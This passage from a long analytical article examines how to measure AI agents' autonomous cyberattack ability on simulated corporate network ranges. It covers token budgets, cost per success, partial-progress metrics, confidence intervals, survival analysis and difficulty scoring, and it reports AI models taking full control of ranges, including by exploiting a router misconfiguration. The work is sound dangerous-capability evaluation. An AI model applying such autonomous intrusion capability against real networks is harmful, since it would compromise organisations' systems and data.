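|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 100 million | No successes |
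| 30 million | 1 | 290 million | 290 million |
| 50 million | 2 | 460 million | 230 million |
| 60 million | 3 | 540 million | 180 million |
| 100 million | 3 | 820 million | 273 million |

With a limit of 30 million tokens, one run succeeds after 20 million and the other nine use all 30 million, for a total of 290 million tokens per success. Raising the limit to 60 million lowers that figure because two more runs succeed. Above 60 million, the remaining seven runs use more tokens without succeeding. At the Opus price, 180 million tokens would cost about $153.

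AISI found that in both its own data and Irregular's, the cost per success fell and then rose again as the budget grew. It suggested that evaluators look for the lowest point, where they could "maximise capability estimation without overspending". That point shows which budget is most efficient, but it does not reliably show the most the agent can do.

Suppose one of the seven failed runs would have finished after 90 million tokens. With a limit of 100 million, the ten runs would use 810 million tokens for four successes, or about 203 million per success. The most efficient limit would still be 60 million, at 180 million per success. An evaluator who used that limit would report a completion rate of 30%, although the agent reaches 40% with a limit of 100 million. Raising the limit lowers the average number of tokens per success only if each extra success adds fewer tokens to the total than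 the current average, so this method leaves out successes that are possible but add more.

The method also sets the limit too low when there are few successes. Between one success and the next, raising the limit only adds tokens used by failed runs, so the lowest point always falls where a run succeeded. In the example, that is 60 million tokens, so a future run that needed 61 million would count as a failure.

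*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested DeepSeek v4 Flash on the Cybench hacking challenges with a limit of $2.10 per attempt, then used the same logs to work out its results at $0.80. The agent did not know its budget, so it could not have planned differently for the smaller one. It solved 76.1% of the challenges with the $0.80 limit, at a cost of $1.03 per solve, and 86.4% with the $2.10 limit, at $1.45 per solve. The higher limit produced about four more solves, averaged over three attempts at each challenge, and cost an extra $18.45 in total, or roughly $4.60 for each additional solve. The $0.80 limit is therefore enough for someone who wants cheap results, but too low for finding out which challenges the model can solve.

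GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per solve in the study, at $0.42, but it solved only 9.4% of the challenges. It refused in 106 of its 117 attempts, and those refusals cost almost nothing. Cost per solve can therefore make a model look efficient even when it refuses most of the challenges.

### How much is enough?

Wei and colleagues made an early case for basing the budget on what an attacker could afford. They imagined an attacker with 8 hours on an H100, a high-end Nvidia chip, which cost less than $36 at the time. The attacker had a freely available model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, which solved 58% of 36 beginners' hacking challenges on a single attempt. The researchers tried five ways to spend the computing time:

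- making more attempts
- allowing more turns per attempt
- having the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure
- training the model on its own successes
- having the model redesign its scaffold

Having the model rewrite its instructions worked best, raising the success rate by more than 40% relative to the baseline. Part of the gain came from counting a challenge as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which assumes that the attacker can reset the target. The model is weak and the challenges are easy by 2026 standards, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. However, an attacker can still spend money on improving the agent as well as on longer runs, and tests on current ranges that combine a generous token limit with a fixed scaffold cover only the longer runs.

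But an attacker's budget is hard to turn into a single limit. Wei and colleagues cite an estimate that ransomware victims pay more than $1 billion a year. A criminal who expects even a small share of that would not be put off by an $85 run, or by one ten times as long. Such attackers could afford far more than the 100 million tokens that AISI allows. The approach is more useful at the low end, where it shows what someone with little expertise could do with $36, enough for 30 runs of 100 million tokens with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the price AISI gives.

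Evaluators can instead estimate the most an agent can do by raising the budget until the score stops rising. Wei and colleagues recommended this for both the number of attempts and the length of each, and asked evaluators to show that the score had stopped rising. AISI is using a similar rule to define its "minimum informative budgets", checking whether more tokens still let a model solve harder tasks. Its July 2026 post did not include any such budgets for its ranges.

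It is hard to know how long a flat stretch on a range must last before it suggests a real limit, because steps differ greatly in length. An agent may spend 15 million tokens on one step and then complete the next five quickly. A flat stretch is better evidence of a real limit if it is many times longer than the agent's slowest completed step and the log contains no new findings. Both conditions could hold for GLM-5.2, but AISI does not report how many tokens the model spent after step 11.

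A budget that is enough for one model may also be too small for the next. Sonnet 4.5 levelled off on The Last Ones well before 100 million tokens, and an evaluator who had set the limit by its curve might have missed every later success. Some work may already benefit from far larger budgets. On MirrorCode, a test by the research group Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens and made progress that earlier models could not, according to AISI. At the Opus price on The Last Ones, 1 billion tokens would cost about $850.

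Evaluators need repeated runs to measure a completion rate, but long runs leave less money for repeats. An agent with a true completion rate of 26% would still fail ten times in a row about 5% of the time. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97% without affecting the scores. AISI made the tool more cautious for success rates below 1%, because a dangerous-capability test may be meant to detect a single rare success. The trials did not include ranges, where evaluators often plan only ten runs, so there are fewer to cut. The tool also can't correct for a token limit that is too low. On The Last Ones, a limit of 10 million tokens per run would give a completion rate of zero even after a thousand runs.

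Forecasting could reduce the cost further. AISI is developing ways to predict high-budget results from lower-budget runs, and has suggested extending the observed score curves. This may work for a large set of narrow tasks, where success rates have risen fairly steadily with the logarithm of the budget. It is much harder for a single range. The completion rate on The Last Ones is zero at every budget below 30 million tokens, which leaves no trend to extend. The number of steps completed gives more information, but one obstacle can break the pattern. A forecast based on the first seven steps would have put GLM-5.2 slightly ahead of every other model, and one based on the first eleven would have put it level with Opus 4.6.

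Evaluators could also cut costs by starting runs partway through the attack, to test the later steps without repeating the earlier ones each time. But these runs would begin with a short, clean record, and an agent that completed the later steps this way might still fail to reach them in a full run.

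## How should an unfinished attack be reported?

Seven of Mythos Preview's ten runs on The Last Ones in April 2026 ended before the agent controlled the network. The 30% completion rate does not show how far those seven runs got, although a run that stopped at step 31 would worry the owner of a real network far more than one that stopped at step 3. Evaluators therefore usually publish a measure of partial progress as well. Several such measures exist, and the choice of measure can change which of two agents looks more capable.

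### What each measure leaves out

The completion rate is the easiest figure to check and the hardest to inflate, but it doesn't distinguish between agents that never finish. In April, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both had a completion rate of zero on The Last Ones, although Opus 4.6 got considerably further.

The mean number of steps completed distinguishes agents that stop at different points in an attack, because it rises whenever an agent gets further. But it gives every step the same weight, so listing the hosts on a subnet counts as much as taking over the central directory, and designers who record one task as three steps triple that task's influence on the score.

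The number of completed steps is ambiguous when an agent skips some. If evaluators count only the steps an agent performed, one that bypasses 6 of the 32 steps and takes over the network scores 26, below an agent that followed the planned route to step 31 and failed. If they also count the skipped steps, the first agent scores 32 and gets credit for skills it never used. Either rule works if the evaluators state it and report how many runs took a shortcut.

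The number of steps completed is also a poor measure of harm. In an attack on a payroll database, an intruder who has done everything except copy the data has completed nearly all the steps but stolen nothing. On other networks the worst harm is possible much earlier, since an attacker who controls the central directory could lock every computer in the firm even if the designers' objective is still five steps away. It helps to name each milestone after what it lets the attacker do.

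Reporting the furthest milestone puts the result in those terms. Readers need to know which run the milestone comes from, because an agent's best run out of many overstates how far it usually gets. If an agent reaches a milestone in 20% of its runs, the best of five runs will include it 67% of the time and the best of ten 89%. In AISI's July chart of The Last Ones, most lines show an average over ten runs, but some are labelled as a best attempt.

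The consultancy Booz Allen also scored models by how far they advanced, from first access to full administrative control of a defended Windows network. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Booz Allen measured this from traffic records and security logs instead of the models' own claims. But it then combined this score with one from a separate test of finding flaws in compiled software. Two models with quite different abilities could get the same total, so the two scores are more useful when reported separately.

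Evaluators can also weight steps by how long each would take a person. If the first 16 steps of a 32-step attack would take an expert 4 hours and the last 16 would take 16 hours, an agent that stops after step 16 has completed half the steps but only 20% of the work. This keeps trivial steps from counting as much as hard ones, but it measures difficulty for people, and AISI warns that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and has no trouble with others that people find hard. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE* points out that a person may also spend some of the time waiting for a slow calculation, which isn't skilled work. The method also needs a time estimate for every step, and AISI's posts give only the total of 20 hours for The Last Ones.

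Finally, evaluators can report the completion rate among runs that got past the entry host, as with RangeBench's gap between entry and completion. This helps show whether an agent struggles more with breaking in or with what comes afterwards. However, the rate can fall while the agent improves. Suppose that at 20 million tokens, 4 of 10 runs have got past the entry host and 2 have finished, or 50%. At 40 million, 8 have got past it and 3 have finished, or 38%. More runs have reached both points, but the rate now includes slower runs that had few tokens left to finish after getting past the entry host.

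*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) describes the same problem with language models that answer mathematics questions under a token limit. Accuracy among completed answers is the number of correct answers divided by the number completed, and both numbers change as a larger budget lets slower answers finish. Rates among runs that got past the entry are therefore safe to compare only at the same budget and alongside the share of all runs that got that far.

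### What a mean of 22 steps can hide

At any budget *B*, each step adds 1 to the count of a run that has completed it and 0 to the count of any other run. The mean is therefore the sum of the shares of runs that have completed each step:

mean steps at *B* = *F₁*(*B*) + *F₂*(*B*) + … + *F₃₂*(*B*),

where *Fⱼ*(*B*) is the share of runs that have completed step *j* by *B*. The identity holds even if the steps depend on one another or agents complete them out of order.

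For Mythos Preview at 100 million tokens, the shares of runs completing each of the 32 steps added up to a mean of about 22 steps. The last step, the takeover, was completed in 30% of runs and so contributed 0.3 steps to that mean. If three other runs had stopped at step 31, getting them through the last step would have doubled the completion rate to 60% but raised the mean from about 22 to 22.3.

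The three full runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps, so the other seven runs averaged about 18 steps each. If AISI rounded the ten-run mean to the nearest whole number, the average for those seven could be anywhere from 17.0 to 18.4. This assumes that each finished run counted as 32 steps. If the three full runs had each skipped six steps, and AISI had counted only the steps they performed, the other seven would have averaged about 20.

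Very different sets of runs can produce these figures. In pattern 1, all seven unfinished runs stop at step 18. In pattern 2, four stop at step 12 and three at step 25. The table below gives the share of runs that complete each of four steps.

| Pattern | Step 12 | Step 18 | Step 25 | Step 32 | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% | 22.2 |
| 2 | 100% | 60% | 60% | 30% | 21.9 |

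Pattern 1 has a single obstacle, at step 19, and every run that passes it finishes. Pattern 2 has obstacles at steps 13 and 26. An evaluator would investigate different hosts in each case, and a defender would strengthen different parts of the network, but the two patterns would look almost the same on a chart of the mean.

The milestone lines on AISI's charts don't solve this problem, because they are drawn across the mean curve. If there were a milestone at step 20, a mean of 22 would lie above it, even though only three runs in ten would have reached it in pattern 1.

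Plotting a separate curve for each milestone, showing the share of runs that have reached it at each budget, avoids the ambiguity of a mean. If no run skips a milestone, the vertical gap between two neighbouring curves is the share of runs that have reached one milestone but not the next. If the curve for the entry host has levelled off while the curve for directory control is still rising, extra tokens are helping only with the later work. The mean could rise by the same amount if slow runs were catching up on the early steps and none were getting past the main obstacle.

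AISI now argues that evaluations should report capability as a curve over the token budget, especially when performance may still be rising. It says that it reports both how reliably a model succeeds and how hard a task it can reach at each budget. For a single range, curves for four or five milestones would provide much the same information.

### How much ten runs can establish

A completion rate from ten runs is a rough estimate. The Wilson interval, a standard 95% confidence interval for a proportion, shows how rough. For a proportion *p* observed in *n* runs, its limits are

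(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| Result | Completion rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–28% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11–60% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 31–83% |
| 12 of 12 | 100% | 76–100% |

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), fails when *p* is at or near 0 or 1. For 12 successes in 12 runs, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the agent could never fail. A more cautious "exact" method gives 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 runs. Because the interval depends on the method, a report should name the one it used.

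AISI's charts of The Last Ones shade the range between the best and worst runs at each budget, which readers may mistake for a confidence interval. As evaluators add runs, a confidence interval for the mean tends to narrow, but the shaded range can only widen or stay the same. If runs are independent and ties are rare, a new run falls outside the range of the previous runs about 33% of the time after five runs and 18% after ten.

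The band is harder to read when the number of runs changes with the token budget. Several models on AISI's April chart had 15 runs up to 10 million tokens and 5 beyond that. The band can suddenly shrink at that point because ten runs have dropped out, even if the agent's behavior hasn't changed. The mean can jump for the same reason. It could even fall, which is impossible for a fixed set of runs because an agent cannot lose a step it has completed.

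The confidence interval for Mythos Preview's mean is at least about ±5 steps, so the true mean could easily be anywhere from 17 to 27. This rough estimate doesn't require the individual results. It applies the usual formula for a mean of ten values to the case where the results vary least, with three full runs and seven unfinished runs that stopped at almost the same step. The interval would be wider if those seven had stopped at different steps.

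Milestone curves have the same uncertainty at every point. With ten runs, a curve may look flat from 50 to 100 million tokens even if the extra tokens produce a small gain. All these intervals cover only chance variation between runs on one range, not how the agent would do on a different network.

### Why a run stopped

Unfinished runs may have stopped for different reasons, and the reason affects how to count them. Liu and colleagues' AgentCyberRange software records how each run ended, such as in success, a timeout, a failed login to the model's service or a spent step budget. They use this record to separate the agent's failures from faults in the testing equipment. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of context compaction in coding agents, sorts unsuccessful attempts into those that ran out of time, those that ran out of steps, those that submitted a wrong answer, and the rest. On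 one benchmark, the model GLM often hit the time limit under two of the compaction methods, while another model, Devstral, often hit the step limit under methods that compacted after a set number of steps. A single failure rate would conceal this difference, even though raising only one of the limits would have helped one model and done little for the other.

Evaluators should write a rule for handling infrastructure faults before the test. For example, *Morpheus.AI* (2026), a study of agents that build computer models of living tissue, reran an attempt from scratch with the full budget if the sandbox failed or the model's provider had problems. It counted the attempt if the agent ran out of time or produced an invalid file. Only 4 of the 225 runs with the larger model reached the four-hour limit, so readers can tell that the limit had little effect on the results.

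In AISI's test on Zero Energy, its hardest range to date, GPT-6 Astra's result depends on whether an interrupted run is counted. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) states that both models succeeded in "every completed run". The technology editor Mathur gives the counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11, with a twelfth cut short by an infrastructure problem. GPT-6 Astra's result is 11 of 11 (interval 74–100%) if the interrupted run is left out, or 11 of 12 (interval 65–99%) if it counts as a failure. Leaving it out seems fair, since the fault had nothing to do with the model, and publishing the count lets readers do either calculation.

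Even a fair exclusion rule can slightly favour an agent. Equipment has more time to fail during a long run, and GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, according to Help Net Security. If slow runs tend to crash more often, the remaining runs are faster on average than the full set. Rerunning the attempt, as in *Morpheus.AI*, doesn't fully remove this bias, because a slow rerun is also more likely to crash.

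#### Survival analysis

Runs that end at their token limit are censored, and survival analysis provides methods for such data. The best known, the Kaplan–Meier curve, estimates the share of runs that have not yet reached a milestone, using at each point only the runs that were still going and had not reached it. If *nᵢ* such runs remain just before budget *tᵢ*, and *dᵢ* of them reach the milestone at *tᵢ*, the estimated share that has not reached it by *t* is the product of (1 − *dᵢ*/*nᵢ*) over all *tᵢ* ≤ *t*.

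When every run has the same limit and none ends early for another reason, the method gives the same result as simply calculating the share of runs that reached the milestone. It becomes useful when limits differ. Suppose ten runs have a limit of 10 million tokens and five have a limit of 100 million. By 10 million tokens, 6 of the 15 runs have reached the milestone, five with the lower limit and one with the higher. The other four runs with the higher limit continue. One reaches the milestone at 40 million tokens, another at 70 million, and two never do.

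The estimated share of runs that have not reached the milestone by 100 million tokens is 9/15 × 3/4 × 2/3 = 30%, so an estimated 70% have reached it. Dividing all eight successes by 15 gives 53%, which wrongly counts every unsuccessful short run as a failure at 100 million. Using only the five long runs gives 60%, which is a fair estimate but ignores the ten short runs' results over the first 10 million tokens.

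The method assumes that the runs cut off at a given point would have continued much like the runs that went on. This is reasonable if the evaluator chose the limits in advance. The assumption fails if somebody watches the runs and stops those that look stuck, because the remaining runs are then the more promising ones and the estimate comes out too high.

A Kaplan–Meier curve also gives an inaccurate completion rate if the evaluator treats runs in which the agent gives up as censored. Suppose that four of ten runs give up at 20 million tokens, three finish later and three reach the token limit without finishing. The true completion rate is 30%, but treating the four as censored gives 50%, because this amounts to assuming that they would have succeeded as often as the other six.

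Jiang, Fang and Yu avoid this mistake by treating correct and wrong answers as two competing events. Only an answer still unfinished at the token limit counts as censored. In their example, the same model answered a mathematics question correctly in 1,478 tokens on one attempt, answered it wrongly in 3,032 on another, and was still working at the limit of 4,096 on a third. On a range, the competing events would be reaching the objective and stopping without reaching it, whether by giving up or by wrongly claiming success. For each budget, a report can plot three shares that add up to 100%, namely the runs that have succeeded, those that have stopped without success, and those still working.

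Measuring progress from the entry host instead of from the start means that runs have different numbers of tokens left. Under a 100-million-token limit, a run that takes 80 million tokens to get past the entry host has only 20 million left, while a fast run may have 95 million. If agents that are slow at the entry host are also slow afterwards, the limit mainly cuts off the runs that would have needed the most tokens, and the assumption fails even though every run had the same total limit.

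*How Efficient Is Your Agent?* deals with a related problem, predicting how many interactions an agent will need when the evaluator can't afford to continue every run. The paper warns that counting every censored run as a missed prediction makes the predictions too cautious, while ignoring those runs makes them too optimistic. Its solution is to choose at random which runs to continue, with a known probability, and give them extra weight. An evaluator of a range could similarly continue a random quarter of the runs that reach 50 million tokens and count each of them four times. With ten runs, only two or three would continue, so the estimate would be very noisy, but in a test with a hundred runs this could save a lot of money.

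Survival analysis can also summarize a curve in one number, the restricted mean, which is the area under the Kaplan–Meier curve up to a fixed limit. It requires no guess about what happens beyond that limit. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses it for the average number of steps, out of 20, that agents waited before making a claim that ended the episode. On a cyber range, it would be the average number of tokens used before reaching a milestone, with runs that never reach it counted as using the full limit. For example, if three runs succeed at 30, 50 and 70 million tokens and seven use all 100 million without succeeding, the restricted mean is 85 million. Because this number combines speed and success, it should be reported with the completion rate.

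No survival method can reveal what happens past the largest budget that the evaluators tried.

### SOLVE+ and the difficulty of a scenario

Some steps are harder than others, and better statistics don't solve that problem. Irregular has tried to measure difficulty directly. Its *Introducing SOLVE+* presents a scoring system for whole attack scenarios, which the company describes as an early version. The designers score each scenario once, before any model attempts it, so the score doesn't depend on how any agent performs.

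They begin by dividing the scenario into steps. They then rate each step for five capabilities:

- finding vulnerabilities
- developing exploits for them
- gathering intelligence
- avoiding detection, which Irregular calls operational security
- social engineering, meaning the deception of people

Each capability has several parts, and the designers rate each part from 0 to 10 using a reference table. For the breadth of a search, for example, 0 means the challenge supplies the exact target, and 10 means a hardened target with active defenses against reconnaissance. The capability's score is a weighted average of these ratings. A sixth capability, planning and coordination, gets a single score for the whole scenario.

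The five scores *c₁* to *c₅* combine into a score for the step:

step score = ln(*e*^*c₁* + *e*^*c₂* + … + *e*^*c₅* − 4).

Each extra point on the scale stands for a roughly exponential increase in difficulty. The formula converts the scores from that scale, adds them and converts the sum back, so the hardest capability dominates. The 4 cancels the contribution of capabilities that score 0. A step that scores 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for avoiding detection gets 3.2 overall, and two capabilities at 3.0 give 3.7. The same formula then combines the *n* step scores *s₁* to *sₙ*, with planning added separately:

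scenario score = planning/5 + ln(*e*^*s₁* + … + *e*^*sₙ* − (*n* − 1)).

Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario by MITRE, a US research organisation, based on the methods of APT29, a group widely attributed to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Its total difficulty score is 5.4, in the medium band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9. Planning scores 4.2, which adds 0.84 to the total, and the ten steps add the other 4.6. The two hardest steps, moving to a second host (3.4) and collecting and removing data (3.0), are each in the easy band, but the ten steps together would put the scenario in the medium band even without planning.

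For an unfinished attack, the step scores are more useful than the total. By Irregular's formula, the two hardest steps, the seventh and eighth, account for about half of the ten steps' combined difficulty. An agent that stopped after step 6 would complete 60% of the steps but less than half of the difficulty. A report could give both figures, but neither would measure harm, because the attacker in this scenario has already removed some data in the first phase.

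The total depends on how finely the designers divide the attack. Ten steps rated 3.0 each give 5.3 before planning is counted. If the designers split each step in two and rated every half 3.0, the total would rise to 5.9, although the attack was the same. To keep the total at 5.3, they would have to rate each half about 2.4, and the rating tables may be too coarse for that. A long attack can also get a high total even if every step is easy. A chain of 32 steps rated 3.0 each gives 6.4 before planning and could reach 8.4 with it, which is well into the hard band.

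Irregular acknowledges that the ratings are subjective and has colleagues review them before it uses a new scenario. The scale describes difficulty for people, and Irregular's results suggest that different tasks may be hard for models. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on Irregular's FrontierCyber tests of real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 39% of the hard challenges and 30% of the medium ones. The older GPT-5.6 Sol also did slightly better on the hard challenges. The difference could be due to chance or to the particular challenges in each group, but it is a reason not to treat a human scale as a ranking for models.

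The evidence that the scores predict difficulty comes from the parent system, SOLVE, which covers only vulnerabilities and exploits. Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results from 16 challenges in a 2023 Australian hacking contest. The scores explained about 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each challenge and 72% of the variation in the fastest solving time, both on logarithmic scales. Both figures are close to the 88% agreement between those two measures. But 16 challenges is a small sample, none of them was a network attack, and Irregular listed simulated network attacks among what SOLVE did not cover. The method of combining steps and the division of the planning score by 5 still need a comparable test.

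SOLVE+ also requires the designers to know the route. A range with no planted route, such as Zero Energy, has no list of steps to rate in advance. Its evaluators can still define milestones that most routes would pass through, such as obtaining the first working credentials. They would have to judge the difficulty of a particular route after an agent finds it.

An earlier note from Irregular, also called *Introducing SOLVE+*, warned that the single score may be misleading and recommended using the scores for individual capabilities. The same advice applies to results. Irregular reports that GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 59% on CyScenarioBench, its set of multi-step scenarios, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The average doesn't show which capability improved.

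### A worked report

Millbrook is an invented range that imitates a company network with 12 hosts in 3 subnets. The attack route built into it has 20 steps and 4 milestones: taking control of a first host (step 4), reusing a credential on a second host (step 9), taking control of the central directory (step 15) and removing the payroll data (step 20). A report on one model's results could begin with the test conditions.

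| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Budget | 100 million tokens per run, no separate time limit, and the agent knows the budget |
| Token counting | All text read and written, including text reread each turn and text used for summaries |
| Model | Model X, checkpoint of 3 September, highest reasoning setting |
| Scaffold | One agent with a command line and a notes file, version 2.3, no specialised attack software |
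| Compaction | Begins at 130,000 tokens, with summaries of up to 10,000 |
| Safeguards | Developer's cyber filters off, the model's own refusals unchanged |
| Starting access | A connection to the staff subnet without credentials, confirmed before every run |
| Hints | The objective and the subnet's addresses, with no map and no named weaknesses |
| Defences and internet | No active defenders, no penalty for alerts, no internet access |
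| Human time | 12 hours, estimated by the designers without a timed attempt |
| Scoring | A program checks the state of each host, and skipped steps earn no credit |
| Runs | 13 started, 12 counted |
| Excluded | 1 run, after a server failed at 8 million tokens, rerun from scratch with the full budget |

Even the entries that look minor can change a result. Booz Allen's ranking of models disappeared when somebody added a cheap piece of software, according to The Next Web, so a score is hard to use without a description of the scaffold. Testers need to check starting access as well as describe it. On Zero Energy, a mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services that AISI had meant to be out of reach at the start. AISI disclosed the mistake, so readers can allow for it.

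The report would then list every run. The four milestone columns show how many million tokens the agent had used when it reached each milestone.

| Run | First host | Second host | Directory | Payroll data | Steps | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 28 | 41 | 20 | Finished |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 36 | 58 | 17 | Finished, bypassing steps 11–13 |
| 3 | 6 | 22 | 47 | 83 | 20 | Finished |
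| 4 | 5 | 18 | 44 | – | 18 | Token limit |
| 5 | 8 | 24 | 71 | – | 16 | Token limit |
| 6 | 6 | 19 | – | – | 14 | Token limit |
| 7 | 9 | 33 | – | – | 12 | Token limit |
| 8 | 7 | 28 | – | – | 12 | Token limit |
| 9 | 12 | 64 | – | – | 10 | Token limit |
| 10 | 6 | – | – | – | 7 | Gave up at 31 million |
| 11 | 14 | – | – | – | 6 | Gave up at 52 million |
| 12 | – | – | – | – | 3 | Token limit |

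These rows contain everything needed for the milestone curves. At four budgets, the curves have the following values:

| Milestone | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First host | 75% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| Second host | 0% | 50% | 67% | 75% |
| Directory | 0% | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Payroll data | 0% | 0% | 8% | 25% |

Three of the 12 runs finished the attack, a completion rate of 25% with a Wilson interval of 9% to 53%. The runs completed 12.9 steps on average, or 13.2 if the steps that run 2 bypassed are counted. Of the 11 runs that took over a first host, 27% finished.

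The curve for the first host is flat after 25 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably not help much. The curve for the payroll data rose from 8% to 25% over the last doubling of the budget. That increase is only two more successes in 12 runs, which is weak evidence of a trend, but the 25% is best read as a lower bound on what the agent could do with more tokens.

The rows also show which failures to investigate. In runs 4 and 5, the agent took control of the directory and then ran out of tokens. In run 4, it had 56 million tokens left when it took control, more than any successful run needed for the rest of the attack, so it may have met a real obstacle. In run 5, it had only 29 million left, and run 3 needed 36 million to finish from the same point. The agent may have been too slow in run 5, so that failure is weak evidence about whether it could take the data. In runs 10 and 11,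 the agent gave up with much of its budget unused, so the evaluators should read those logs before they consider a higher limit.

The 12 runs used 965 million tokens. At an average price of $0.80 per million, they cost $772, or $257 per success, and the excluded run cost another $6. The median successful run cost only $46, because that figure excludes the nine failed runs. AISI's published costs for Zero Energy, $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, are also medians for successful runs. Excluding failures hardly matters for those models, since nearly every run succeeded, but on Millbrook an attacker who budgeted $46 for the payroll data would probably fail to get it.

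## What does finishing a range show about a real network?

Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, one of AISI's ranges, in April 2026. The ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI listed the same gaps again in July.

AISI therefore concluded that the model could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*. Each qualification matches a feature of the range, which had about 20 hosts, contained weaknesses that its designers had put there, and gave the model a starting position on the network. AISI said it could not be sure that the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

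Defenders could change the ranking of agents as well as their success rates. Suppose agent A contacts every host and tries every login it finds, finishing 60% of its runs and setting off 500 alerts per run. Agent B chooses its targets carefully, finishing 30% of its runs and setting off 5 alerts per run. A looks twice as capable on an undefended range, but B may be the greater threat to a company with a competent security team.

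AISI has since built a series of harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and some automated protection, but still has nobody responding to attacks.

### The Zero Energy network

Zero Energy imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency that advises organisations on computer security, helped review the design. According to Help Net Security's account of AISI's technical report, the network has three Active Directory forests, which are separate directories with their own accounts and administrators. One serves the corporate offices, one network management, and one research and development. An intruder who controls the corporate forest does not automatically control the other two.

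The company also follows much of the standard security advice. Staff use single sign-on, so one central service checks their logins. Administrators do privileged work from a dedicated workstation, which helps keep their credentials off ordinary computers. Hosts sign or encrypt their internal traffic, so an intruder who intercepts it can't simply read or alter it. Endpoint protection software monitors individual machines for malicious activity.

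Each agent started without credentials on a machine that could reach the network and ran Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with security-testing tools. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest, with no hints about how to do so. To prove it had succeeded, it had to recover the main administrator account's password hash, a scrambled form of the password that an attacker can reuse as a credential. A computer can easily check the hash, but an industrial spy who recovered it would still have to find the valuable research and copy it out.

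AISI had cut off internet access, unlike in the July tests in which agents acted against real organisations. It also monitored the agents separately to keep them within the range, according to the Romanian news site CursDeGuvernare (*2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*).

The designers chose not to plant a route to the objective. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the NCSC's review of the design did not find a complete route either, though it relies on another site's summary for this detail. Without a known route, there is no proof that an attack is possible. If every model had failed, AISI could not have told whether the agents were too weak or the network had no way through.

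### The results

| Model | Result | Median time per success | Median cost per successful run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Solved in 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Solved in 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Solved in no run | – | – |

AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on 10–13 November 2026, shortly before OpenAI released the model (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The headline refers to the fastest of the 12 runs, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took almost three times as long.

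GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret because Help Net Security's account omits the token limit and the number of Sol's runs. The 95% Wilson interval for Sol's completion rate would be 0% to 24% if it failed 12 out of 12 runs, or 0% to 43% if it failed 5 out of 5. Both intervals are well below GPT-6.2 Astra's, which starts at 76%.

The token limit could also explain some of Sol's failures. The limit must have been at least 73.1 million tokens, because GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used that many, and it may have been much higher. If the two Astra models cost the same per token, GPT-6 Astra's median cost of $429 would correspond to about 187 million tokens. Checking Sol's logs would establish whether it was still making discoveries when its runs ended. Astra runs finished the range, so Sol did not fail because the range was impossible.

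The Astra models also worked in a way that AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the hardened services, designed experiments to test them, and combined what they learned on different systems. They used their knowledge of cryptography and of how network protocols and operating systems work internally, and they built or repaired their own tools. AISI takes this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving.

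Some of the change may come from the test rather than the models. An agent on a range with planted weaknesses can often succeed by recognising a known problem and applying a known technique, so it has less reason to experiment. In earlier tests agents could also download tools from the internet, whereas on Zero Energy they had to use what was on the starting machine or write their own. To find out how much the models had changed, AISI could run an older model such as Mythos Preview on Zero Energy and look for the same behaviour, including in failed runs.

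### The router fault

Zero Energy's designers meant the agents to break into outward-facing hosts before they could reach the internal network. A mistake in the router's configuration let the agents skip this stage. From the starting machine, an agent could make its connections appear to come from inside the range, which let it reach protected services and the servers that run the central directories. AISI had missed the fault in its own checks, according to Diario TI.

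Mathur quotes AISI as calling this starting point "assumed compromise", meaning that the attacker is already inside the network. The agents still had no login credentials. The 23 successes therefore show what the models can do after initial access, but provide very little evidence about whether they could have broken in from outside.

The fault also weakened a defence that should have worked later in the attack. An agent that can imitate an internal connection avoids some of the limits that firewalls place on traffic between subnets. Future tests will have to show how much harder the attack is when the separation between subnets works.

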